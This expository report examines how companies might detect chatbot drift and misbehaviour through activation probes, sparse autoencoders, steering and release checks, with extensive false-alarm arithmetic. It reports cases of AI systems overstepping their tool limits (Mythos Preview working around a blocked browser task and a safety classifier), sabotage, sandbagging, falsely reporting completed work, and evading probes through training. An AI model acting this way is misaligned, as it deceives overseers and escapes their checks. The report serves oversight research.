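Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it is an alternative to inspection. It assumes that test requests come from the same population as real ones. The misuse forecasts concerned single requests, such as how to make chlorine gas. Long conversations are harder to sample because each message depends on the reply before it.

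### What changes over a long conversation?

Models can drift significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, according to a 2024 study cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). The study suggested that this happens because the model gives less attention to the system prompt as the rest of the text grows.

The best evidence that length itself can make a model more dangerous comes from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected these transcripts, replayed parts of them to newer models and had another model grade the replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual history of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. Longer histories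 also produced more delusional and romantic replies, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy.

Some drift appears early in a conversation and then stays. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied real coding sessions at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model that normally denies having preferences might now choose Python. On one very long session, 17 of 23 models answered noticeably less in their usual manner than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. Across 57 sessions, the change had often happened by the first measurement. A favourite language is harmless, but the timing is useful because testers do not need a thousand-turn conversation to expose a fault that starts early.

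These studies judged models by what they wrote. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each character. Another model removed the answers that were out of character. The researchers averaged the activations for each remaining role, then computed

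assistant axis = average activation as the normal assistant − average activation across the roles

A high reading along this direction means the model is close to its usual assistant persona. The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The readings stayed in the normal range when the subject was coding or writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The messages that lowered the readings most included emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature. Users asked Bing Chat similar questions in some of its long sessions.

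The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that the drift was less gradual than the word implies, and that a long conversation matters partly because it leads people to send messages they would never open with. If so, a tester could reproduce some of the drift by sending those messages in a short conversation. That might not work for a state that takes hours to build up, and 15 turns are too few to show such a state.

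### Does the internal change come before the bad reply?

Inspection can give an early warning only if the reading changes while the replies are still acceptable. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving a model a role and a harmless question, measuring its position on the axis, and then making a harmful request. Models that had moved further from the assistant persona complied more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in how often models complied. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But a model playing a demon was more harmful than one playing an angel, even though both were about equally far from the assistant. A reading far from the assistant persona is a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but it is weak evidence that the model is about to misbehave.

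*Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result from 200 conversations among teams of ten AI agents, all running on a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured how closely each agent's activations matched directions for its task, its role and the current state of the work. Normal turns averaged 0.81 on this measure, and 87% of failures came within two turns of the reading falling below 0.55. In one conversation, an agent's match with its role fell from 0.83 to 0.39 over five turns, by which point the agent was doing another agent's job.

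Two turns would be enough time for software to intervene. However, the 87% is a share of failures, so it does not measure how often the reading dipped without a failure. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that none of the earlier multi-turn studies it reviews had calibrated a warning signal to a fixed rate of false alarms. The failures were also errors such as using an out-of-date budget, which may look quite different inside a model from growing hostility.

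Probes can also predict failures within a single response. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained a simple probe on the activations of models that reason in writing before they answer. It predicted unsafe answers better than people or text classifiers that read the reasoning, and it did so before the reasoning was complete. Probe warnings are less reliable when the reasoning looks safe. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes detected only 38 to 42% of harmful replies that followed such reasoning, with the threshold set to flag 5% of safe replies.

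A warning sign can also be spread across several messages. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examined sequences of actions by AI agents that were unsafe as a whole although every message in them was harmless. The danger could be detected in the agents' activations, but along a direction almost at right angles to the one for harmful content, so an inspector with a probe for harmful content would have missed it.

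The most serious objection is that a direction's meaning may change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones in a 27-billion-parameter model. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers as true.

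The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples so that they no longer fooled it, then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about consciousness. An inspector who tested the probe with general knowledge questions halfway through the conversation would have found nothing wrong. The effect was weaker in a smaller version of the model and almost absent in the smallest, so it could be stronger in commercial models.

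This makes it risky to build a hostility probe from short exchanges and rely on it two hours into an argument. The inspector could add long conversations to the probe's training data, but would have to find the right ones, which is the original problem. Results from Lu and colleagues and from Pramanik and colleagues show that some readings remain useful for at least a while. Each new probe needs to be tested on conversations as long as those in which a company plans to use it.

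### Can steering replace the long conversation?

An inspector who knows the direction in which a model drifts can push it that way in the first message. Lu and colleagues told three models to act as professionals such as economists and lawyers, then asked them about themselves. Qwen normally answered that it was a language model, but when the researchers steered it away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made two of the three models speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

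Steering a model in that direction takes little effort and shows what kind of character lies there. If it turns one candidate model into a poet and another into a bully, the company has good reason to test the second more thoroughly. But the company can't use steering to estimate how often users will meet the bully, because steering may have put the model into a state that no conversation would produce. One safeguard is to measure how far the model drifts in real conversations and steer no further than that.

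The problem of changing directions also affects steering. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering a model in the same way could have opposite effects on its answers at different points in a conversation. A result from the first message may therefore not hold at the hundredth.

### Can an inspector read the weights without any text?

A model's weights determine how it will respond to every possible conversation, so in principle they contain the information needed to find failures that appear only in long or unusual ones, but researchers can read only small parts of them. Liu and Deng interpret a sparse autoencoder's features without running any text through the model. They multiply a feature's direction by the model's vocabulary table, much as the logit lens does with an activation, and list the words the feature makes more likely. One feature promoted "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

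By their criteria, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models had a clear meaning of this kind. To check the method, they removed such features and measured the effect on the predicted word. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing the feature with a clear meaning had a larger effect than removing a comparable feature without one. But this check required prompts that activated the features.

With this method, an inspector could list the features that promote insults before holding any conversations. But every large model probably has some, and the inspector could not tell from the list whether they become active after the fortieth correction. The dictionary also depends indirectly on the text its makers used to train it, so short training passages would limit it here as they would for Bing Chat.

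Testers could also ask the model about its behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic announced "introspection adapters", additions to a model that train it to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. The method worked on models that researchers had fine-tuned in very different ways. It could reveal a habit without testers having to reproduce the conversation that triggers it. It seems better suited to something a model learned directly, such as promoting a product, than to a mood that emerges from the model's exchanges with an angry user.

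### Why are realistic long conversations hard to fake?

Inspectors who need long conversations could have AI models play the users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and tended to give all their information at once. When the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. On an index of human likeness, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

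These faults are serious in a test for hostility because many of Bing's insults followed arguments, and a simulated user who politely drops the subject would never start an argument. A tester can instruct the simulator to be stubborn, but must first think of testing with a stubborn user.

A simulated user may also influence the model under test. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate for 20 turns. Each model settled into a characteristic style when it talked to a copy of itself, and some models pulled their partners towards their own style. An inspector who examines a model after 50 turns with a simulated user might therefore be measuring the simulator's influence. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using three different models as users, and found drift with all three.

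The longer a simulated conversation is, the more likely some imperfection will reveal that it is a test. If each message has a 2% chance of revealing this, the chance that none does is 74% in a 15-message conversation and 13% in a 100-message one.

Researchers have made some progress on the realism of Petri, Anthropic's tool for having an AI agent audit another model. They measure it by showing a judge an audit transcript and a real one and counting how often the judge picks the audit as more realistic. A perfect imitation would score about 50%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that the same team's earlier attempt, a tool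 for writing realistic prompts, improved the first message but not the transcript as a whole. However, *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that judges tend to favour whichever transcript they read second, and that the measure often overstates realism even after correcting for this, so these scores may be too high.

Real transcripts avoid most of these problems, but outsiders can rarely get them. Moore and colleagues released only short excerpts because they could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer histories. A company can replay its own logs to a new model, if its privacy promises allow it. But the user in the log is responding to the old model. If the new model would have calmed an argument at turn 10, the user's anger at turn 40 is no longer realistic.

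Inspection has an advantage in long conversations because it can check every turn without generating a reply each time. Lampinen and colleagues found that replaying a conversation changed a model's internal representations in much the same way as holding one, even when another model had written the script. As a model reads through a transcript once, it computes activations for every turn, so a probe can take 100 readings from a 100-turn conversation. Testing behaviour at each of those turns would require the company to generate and grade 100 replies. With a probe, it can generate replies only where the readings look worrying. It could therefore screen far more old conversations for the same money, provided the probe still works at turn 100.

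### Reading activations in live use

A company can also run the probe on real conversations as they happen. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a working example on a model with 8 billion parameters. When the user sends a message, the software takes the activation a at the end of it and computes a score for each of six traits, including toxicity and sycophancy:

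s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here v is the difference between the model's average activation when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite. If v is (0, 3, 4) and a is (2, 3, 4), the score is 25/25 = 1. The calculation takes little computing power and finishes before the model starts to reply. In an experiment with 246 people, those who could see the scores change during the chat were modestly better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers had validated the scores on models instructed to show a trait at a given strength, which is easier than detecting unplanned drift.

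Monitoring a model's internals during live use solves the problem of coverage. If a product has 100,000 long conversations a day, the 6,000 that a tester would struggle to simulate take place in under an hour and a half. If one in 2,000 goes wrong, about three users will encounter the failure in that time. Because this monitoring starts after release, it cannot prevent the release itself, but it can sometimes stop a bad reply.

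Lu and colleagues tried one way of doing so, which they call activation capping. If the reading along the assistant axis falls below a minimum τ, the software raises it to τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5, the software adds 2 units of v when the reading is 3 and nothing when it is 7. In two models, capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings, so this somewhat overstates the result.

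They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Llama had gradually become a simulated user's closest companion and then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. This is good evidence that the drift helped cause the harmful replies, although it comes from a handful of conversations. Nobody appears to have published a trial of capping in a commercial chatbot.

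A monitor that reads only the text can also stop a reply before the user sees it, so inspecting the model's internals during a conversation is worth adding mainly when they change before the text does, or when no single message looks bad.

Before full release, a company could take live readings of the model's internal activity during a small trial, with few enough users for staff to read every flagged conversation. This would be a good way to look for faults like those of Mythos Preview, whose worst behaviour came in long sessions that 24 hours of tests had not covered. At full scale, 100,000 conversations a day with 100 replies each would produce 10 million readings, and staff could check only a tiny fraction of them.

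## How many false alarms would an internal check raise?

A monitor that takes 10 million readings a day and wrongly flags 1% of them raises 100,000 false alarms a day. Nobody can investigate that many, and staff who find nothing in the first few hundred will probably stop looking. A check before release takes far fewer readings, but it involves the same trade-off between missing bad models and flagging harmless ones.

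A check's sensitivity is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Most checks produce a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones, so a sensitivity figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

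Suppose a company makes 1,000 updates, of which 20 are bad, and its check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The check flags 18 of the bad updates and 49 of the 980 good ones. That makes 67 alarms, of which only 18, or 27%, are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of updates that are bad, s is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate. Because good updates are so much more common, the false positive rate matters most. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of real alarms only to 29%, but cutting the false positive rate to 1% would increase it to 65%.

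Even the original check is useful. An update that passes has a 0.2% chance of being bad, down from 2% before the check, and the company can look harder at the 67 that fail. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so a false positive rate of 5% would have led to roughly one unnecessary investigation every four years. False alarms become a serious problem when a company runs many checks at once or applies one to every conversation.

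### Fifty features at once

Suppose an inspector monitors 50 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, each representing a concept such as deception, and flags any transcript that ranks in the top 1% for at least one of them. If the features are independent, about 61% of transcripts (0.99⁵⁰) avoid every flag and the other 39% are flagged. With 10,000 transcripts, that is nearly 4,000 to read, or about 330 hours at five minutes each.

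To flag only 1% of transcripts in total, the inspector would have to limit each feature to its top 0.02%, and would miss more bad behaviour. The true figure would be lower than 39% because real features overlap. For example, a transcript that activates a feature for deception will often activate one for concealment too. But a rule based on percentiles would still flag some transcripts even if all of them were harmless.

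### Why is a feature active when nothing is wrong?

A feature for a concept can be active whenever the model is processing that concept, for any purpose. A deception feature may be active because the model is summarising a fraud trial, writing dialogue for a con artist or refusing to help someone lie.

One Mythos Preview session shows how little a label can reveal about the model's attitude. A safety classifier had stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. A "policy violation" feature was active when the model tried to add the setting, and again when it agreed that the classifier was right to block it. (The model then tried a workaround, which the classifier also blocked.)

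Refusals may be especially hard to distinguish from actual bad actions, since amplifying the feature for unsafe code made an early Mythos Preview more likely to refuse a risky search for credentials. In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate amplification made a bad action more common, while strong amplification made it rarer. The company suspects that such features represent both the act and disapproval of it. If they work the same way without amplification, raising the threshold for an alarm could exclude some real bad actions and still flag the refusals.

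### Anthropic's training monitor

Anthropic had to deal with all of these problems when it monitored Mythos Preview's post-training, the first time it had used features on this scale. It began with a list of concepts, including cheating on tasks, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated system wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to find the matching SAE features. The researchers also added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

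At intervals during training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if this maximum reached the 99th percentile of a separate calibration set. A system built on Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as reading about the concept or writing fiction. It filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst clusters.

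The monitor found real misbehaviour. In one case, Mythos Preview could not complete a web browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active while it did this. Anthropic published several cases like this, but the monitor's false positive rate is unknown because Anthropic did not publish how many transcripts it flagged, how many of those were worth reading or how many transcripts containing misbehaviour it missed.

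The sorting step probably matters more than the exact threshold. In the example of 1,000 updates, if a second check removed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, about 21 alarms would remain, 16 of them real. The share of real alarms would rise from 27% to 77%. But sorting can lose real cases. If a model's story concealed a real plan, for example, a filter that removes fiction might discard it.

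Using the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in long transcripts, because they have more chances to produce a high reading. If each piece of text has a one in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a transcript of 1,000 pieces has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 50,000 pieces has a 39% chance. An inspector should therefore compare transcripts of similar length.

### An average can hide a saboteur

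The alternative is to average the scores, but a blind audit at Anthropic in January 2026 shows that this can go badly wrong. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to evade an audit. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An AI agent tested all five on about 700 scenarios and scored the transcripts for qualities such as misaligned behaviour. These scores were based only on what the models did, but averaging scores from activations raises the same difficulty.

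Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results and sorted all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

The average scores exposed only one saboteur, which the researchers had trained on the most blatant examples. The other two looked no worse than the harmless models, and the AI agent's summaries did not identify them as saboteurs, even though some of their transcripts contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage. Suppose ten of a model's 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is 2.04, which is easy to miss, but a list of the ten highest scores would reveal the problem. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading high-scoring transcripts.

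The harmless models also aroused suspicion. One of them, while acting as a monitor, gave a report that was clearly false and misleading. Bowman looked for more evidence of sabotage, found nothing clear and did not conclude that the model was a saboteur. Both harmless models also behaved worse on average than the public version of Sonnet 4.5. If the auditors had used the public version as their baseline, they would have caught all three saboteurs from the averages, but could have wrongly suspected the harmless models as well.

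Clearing both harmless models is encouraging, but a sample of two gives almost no information about the false positive rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged 70% of harmless models would still clear both 9% of the time.

### How often are deception probes wrong?

Published figures for probes range from excellent to poor. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, if one in every 1,000 replies were deceptive, a company would still get about ten false alarms for each deceptive reply it caught.

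Results have been worse in less tidy situations. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (*AgentDecept*, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks under pressure and checked whether they reported their actions truthfully. One agent ran out of permitted queries before it had deleted any emails, then told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones. The researchers fed transcripts like this to a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations to detect false claims. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, where 1 is a perfect score.

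That would pass the minimum AUC of 0.95 that Seth and Sankarapu suggest. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 19% of the runs containing false claims. The runs averaged 16 turns, so the probe has many chances to raise a false alarm in a harmless run. The last column of the table shows how often a harmless run would raise a false alarm if each turn were independent.

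| Neutral turns flagged | Runs with false claims caught | Harmless 16-turn runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 15% |
| 2% | 57% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

Turns in the same run resemble each other, so the true figures in the last column are probably lower. The 100% is also uncertain because it comes from only 37 runs, and a probe that missed 8% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 37. Even so, a high AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm. A company should set a minimum sensitivity at a stated false positive rate, counted per conversation if staff will review whole conversations.

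A model's harmless habits can also set off probes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of whether investigators could tell which models were deliberately underperforming. In the first round, the investigators judged only one of five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones. They had relied mainly on the models' answers and on how different prompts changed their scores. Their deception probes did better and correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models, but the investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on them. They had reason for caution, because odd habits of speech that the organisers had given some of the models kept setting the probes off.

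### Can an NLA's explanation be false?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) confabulates, meaning it invents details and presents them as fact. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a royal dynasty, although the text did not mention them. Its output may therefore be no easier to judge than a score, even though it is written in English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these inventions by having another model pick out checkable claims from the NLA's descriptions and compare them with the original text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and further training did not reduce that share. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the text's subject. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring pieces of text were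 also more likely to be true.

The researchers tried using the NLA's second half, the reconstructor, to detect false claims in descriptions. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstructed activation became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

All these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim that the model is trying to avoid detection would set off an alarm, but it is much harder to check. Suppose one in every 1,000 NLA descriptions falsely mentioned such a motive. An inspector who read 50 descriptions of each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned it, would wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts. If one in every 100 descriptions did, the inspector would wrongly flag 39%.

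Requiring two mentions instead of one would reduce that 5% to about 0.1% if the mistakes were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because whatever causes one mistake may cause another nearby. The stricter rule would also miss a motive that the model represents only briefly. An NLA description is therefore a good reason to investigate a transcript, but not enough to block a release by itself.

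### Setting a threshold from past good releases

A company could set its threshold by running the check on earlier releases that turned out well and recording the highest score. If a new release is also good, and comes from the same kind of process as the earlier ones, each of them is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new release exceeds all m earlier ones, and so raises a false alarm, is

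1 / (m + 1)

With five good releases, the false positive rate is 17%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 good releases, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. At OpenAI's rate of five major updates a year, 19 would take nearly four years. The company could add harmless candidates that it never released, but candidates from the same training run might be too alike to show how much real updates vary.

The earlier releases also need to have behaved well on the trait being checked. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was rather sycophantic, so some flattery would have passed as normal under a threshold based on it.

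A threshold for individual conversations is easier to set because there are far more of them, but the choice of conversations matters. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested probes that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged 12–26%, depending on the model and the collection of prompts. When the researchers set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, the false positive rate returned to about 5%, but the average share of jailbreaks detected fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, that share was 19–42%.

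Changing the model can also shift the scores. A new version may write longer replies, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes were highly sensitive to length. Anthropic found that the effect of individual features on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during post-training, so the same reading may mean something different in the next version. Checks on text can have the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes one that, at its chosen threshold, raised no alarms on two models' calibration replies. On new legitimate tasks, it flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of the other's.

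Setting a new threshold for each version can hide the fault. If a candidate flatters everyone, a threshold at its own 99th percentile will still flag only 1% of its replies. The company could instead adjust the scores using conversations where the fault is unlikely to appear, such as requests to convert units, and then apply the old threshold to conversations about users' plans. The adjustment depends on choosing a broad enough set of conversations. In the test by Taylor and colleagues, one harmless model's probe scores looked suspiciously high compared with its scores on a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger, more varied set.

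### What if the company trains the alarm away?

A company with a probe for contempt might be tempted to reward the model for keeping the probe's score low. Training can lower the score by removing the contempt, or by changing how the model represents it so that the probe no longer detects it.

The three-number probe from earlier can give the same score whether training removes contempt or moves it to another direction. The probe's weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) and its constant is −2.5. The activation (2, 3, 4), which contains 2 units of contempt along the direction (1, 0, 0), gives a probability of 73%. If training removes the contempt, the activation becomes (0, 3, 4) and the probability falls to 50%. If training instead moves all the contempt to the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6), the activation becomes (0, 4.6, 2.8) and the probability also falls to 50%.

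In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to lower the score of a probe for harmful content. The models learned to evade a fixed probe and went on giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the answers became much less harmful, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmful content in the activations. The models trained this way rarely refused outright. One responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by explaining that a "bomb" was an especially delicious dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas.

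*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The original probe became much less reliable when training could directly adjust the activations the probe read, but remained largely reliable when training used its score only to reward or penalise whole replies. In most cases, a probe retrained on the new model could detect the concept again.

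These results weaken the case for never training on internal signals. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* finds no fundamental reason to forbid such training, but acknowledges the worry that it would break tools companies need for auditing. That worry is strong for a release check, because even if a retrained probe works, its scores are not comparable with the old ones, and the company can no longer use the record of good releases on which it based its threshold.

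Anthropic never used the features in its Mythos Preview monitor as a direct training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor had revealed. Fixing the cause of an alarm is sensible, but retraining until the alarm stops is risky. Suppose a check misses a fault 10% of the time, and the company retrains the model ten times without removing the fault. If the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one faulty version passes. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a second check that it runs only on the version it intends to release.

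## Could inspection keep up with frequent updates?

A company could inspect every change to its chatbot if most checks took an hour or less and it ran the slow ones only on new models. It could probably afford the computing, but expert time is scarcer, and the few days before a launch are not enough to test long sessions properly.

### How often do chatbots change?

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list nine changes to ChatGPT's general-purpose models between 10 January and 18 March 2026, not counting retirements. OpenAI released two new models, updated its fast "Instant" models three times and changed the system prompt once to make the default personality more conversational. The other three changes adjusted how long a model thinks before answering. One of these, on 10 January, was partly a mistake, because OpenAI had not meant to lower GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking setting. It restored the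 setting on 4 February.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list new or updated language models on at least seven dates in September and October 2026. In September, OpenAI also changed what its models could do by letting them use plugins during voice conversations and introducing agents that keep working between conversations.

Anthropic's *Release notes* show 13 launches of Claude models between 15 October 2025 and 7 October 2026, or about one a month. The last three came within about two weeks. System prompts also change between launches. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 received a new prompt three months after its release. Sometimes the model and the prompt change together, as they did when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced 4.6 (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). An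 inspector then has to test the new model with the old prompt to tell which change caused a difference.

Public notes leave out some of these changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers records an update on 24 June 2026 to the Instant model used in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's list of model releases omits it. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and says that other chats use unpublished versions. A code change like the one behind Grok's antisemitic posts may never appear in release notes.

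When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Inspectors therefore also need to check how a new model continues a conversation that an old one began.

### What does each check cost?

Companies publish little about how much computing inspection takes, so most of the figures here are rough estimates. They assume a model with 100 billion parameters, activations of 10,000 numbers, and chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. The test set has 10,000 conversations, each 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

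Processing one piece of text takes about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion in total. Running the whole test set through the model therefore takes nearly three chip-hours, and running it through both the old and the new version takes about six. Once a company has a probe, using it adds only 20,000 operations per piece, a ten-millionth of what the model itself needs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2 million features takes more computation, because the inspector has to compare each activation with every feature. That adds about 40 billion operations per piece, a fifth of the model's own computation. Steering takes even more computation. If an inspector tests 1,000 features on 44 prompts, as OpenAI's researchers did when they looked for the cause of GPT-4o's misalignment, the model has to write at least 44,000 replies. At ten seconds a reply, that takes a little over an hour with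 100 copies of the model.

Training a new SAE takes far more computation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 14 specialised chips to train SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen models. It covered three places in every layer of the two smaller models, which meant 84 SAEs at each setting for the smallest. It had covered only the first nine layers of the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. A release check could use just one SAE, for a middle layer. Training one with 2 million features for the 100-billion-parameter model would take roughly 3,000 chip-hours, using the paper's training set of about 9 billion pieces of text.

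A natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires training two more models, and the published run on a 27-billion-parameter model used 576 chip-hours. If chip-hours grow in proportion to model size, the larger model would need about 2,100, plus preliminary training, which these figures exclude. Reading the results also takes computing. The NLA writes up to about 500 pieces of text for each activation, so 50 activations from each of 1,000 transcripts would produce up to about 25 million pieces.

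| Check | Computing | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Existing probe on both versions | 6 chip-hours (estimate) | An hour (estimate) |
| Existing SAE on both versions | 7 chip-hours, plus steering (estimate) | A few days (estimate) |
| New SAE | 3,000 chip-hours (estimate) | A week or more (estimate) |
| New NLA | 2,100 chip-hours (scaled up from a published figure) | A week or more (estimate) |
| Full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview | Tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts (published) | "Many hundreds" of hours (published) |

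At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a new SAE or NLA would cost less than $10,000. Failed runs and a much larger model could multiply that cost many times, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training an NLA may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Anthropic has nevertheless trained NLAs for at least two of its own models.

Human review is harder to speed up. For Mythos Preview, experts at Anthropic read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. If a full assessment takes 500 hours, 13 launches a year would require about 6,500 hours, or four people working full time. A large company can easily pay four people, but finishing all 500 hours in one day would take about 50 experts working ten hours each.

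### Do old tools work on new versions?

How much work an inspector saves by reusing a tool depends on how much the model has changed. If only the prompt has changed, the weights are the same and the old tools still apply, though unfamiliar text may make their readings less reliable. After further post-training, the old tools will still run but may be less accurate. A newly pretrained model stores its concepts along different directions, so an old probe's weights are useless, but the inspector can reuse the labelled examples to fit a new probe in minutes.

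There is good evidence that an SAE's dictionary can remain useful after some post-training. OpenAI's researchers used an SAE trained on the base model to find the toxic persona feature in fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. But their fine-tuning was short and narrow, and a longer update could teach the model something the old dictionary has no feature for.

Wu and Che tested a more ambitious kind of reuse. They connected a fifth model to their four-model dictionary by fitting only one table of numbers, which translated the dictionary's features into the new model's activations. To see how much this lost, they replaced the fifth model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much its next-word predictions changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same.

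Mistral scored 0.43, about the same as the worst of the four models used to train the dictionary. Qwen scored 1.25, about seven times its score when it was one of the four. Even for Mistral, the shared dictionary left 59% of the variance in the activations unexplained. So reusing a dictionary can work on a model it wasn't trained on, but an inspector can't assume that it will.

Successive versions of one company's chatbot should be more alike than models from rival companies, especially if they share the same pretraining. The company could build the shared dictionary from its own past versions, then search for new behaviour in whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Wu and Che needed only a few hundred transcripts per planted flaw for this search. However, this search would miss anything common to all the reference models. If every past version flattered users, the inspector would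 have to notice that the new version used the existing flattery features more.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from early post-training versions, so it can start building them before the final model exists. But the NLA that succeeded in the auditing game was built from the flawed model itself, so its success doesn't show that an NLA built from an earlier version without the flaw would have revealed it.

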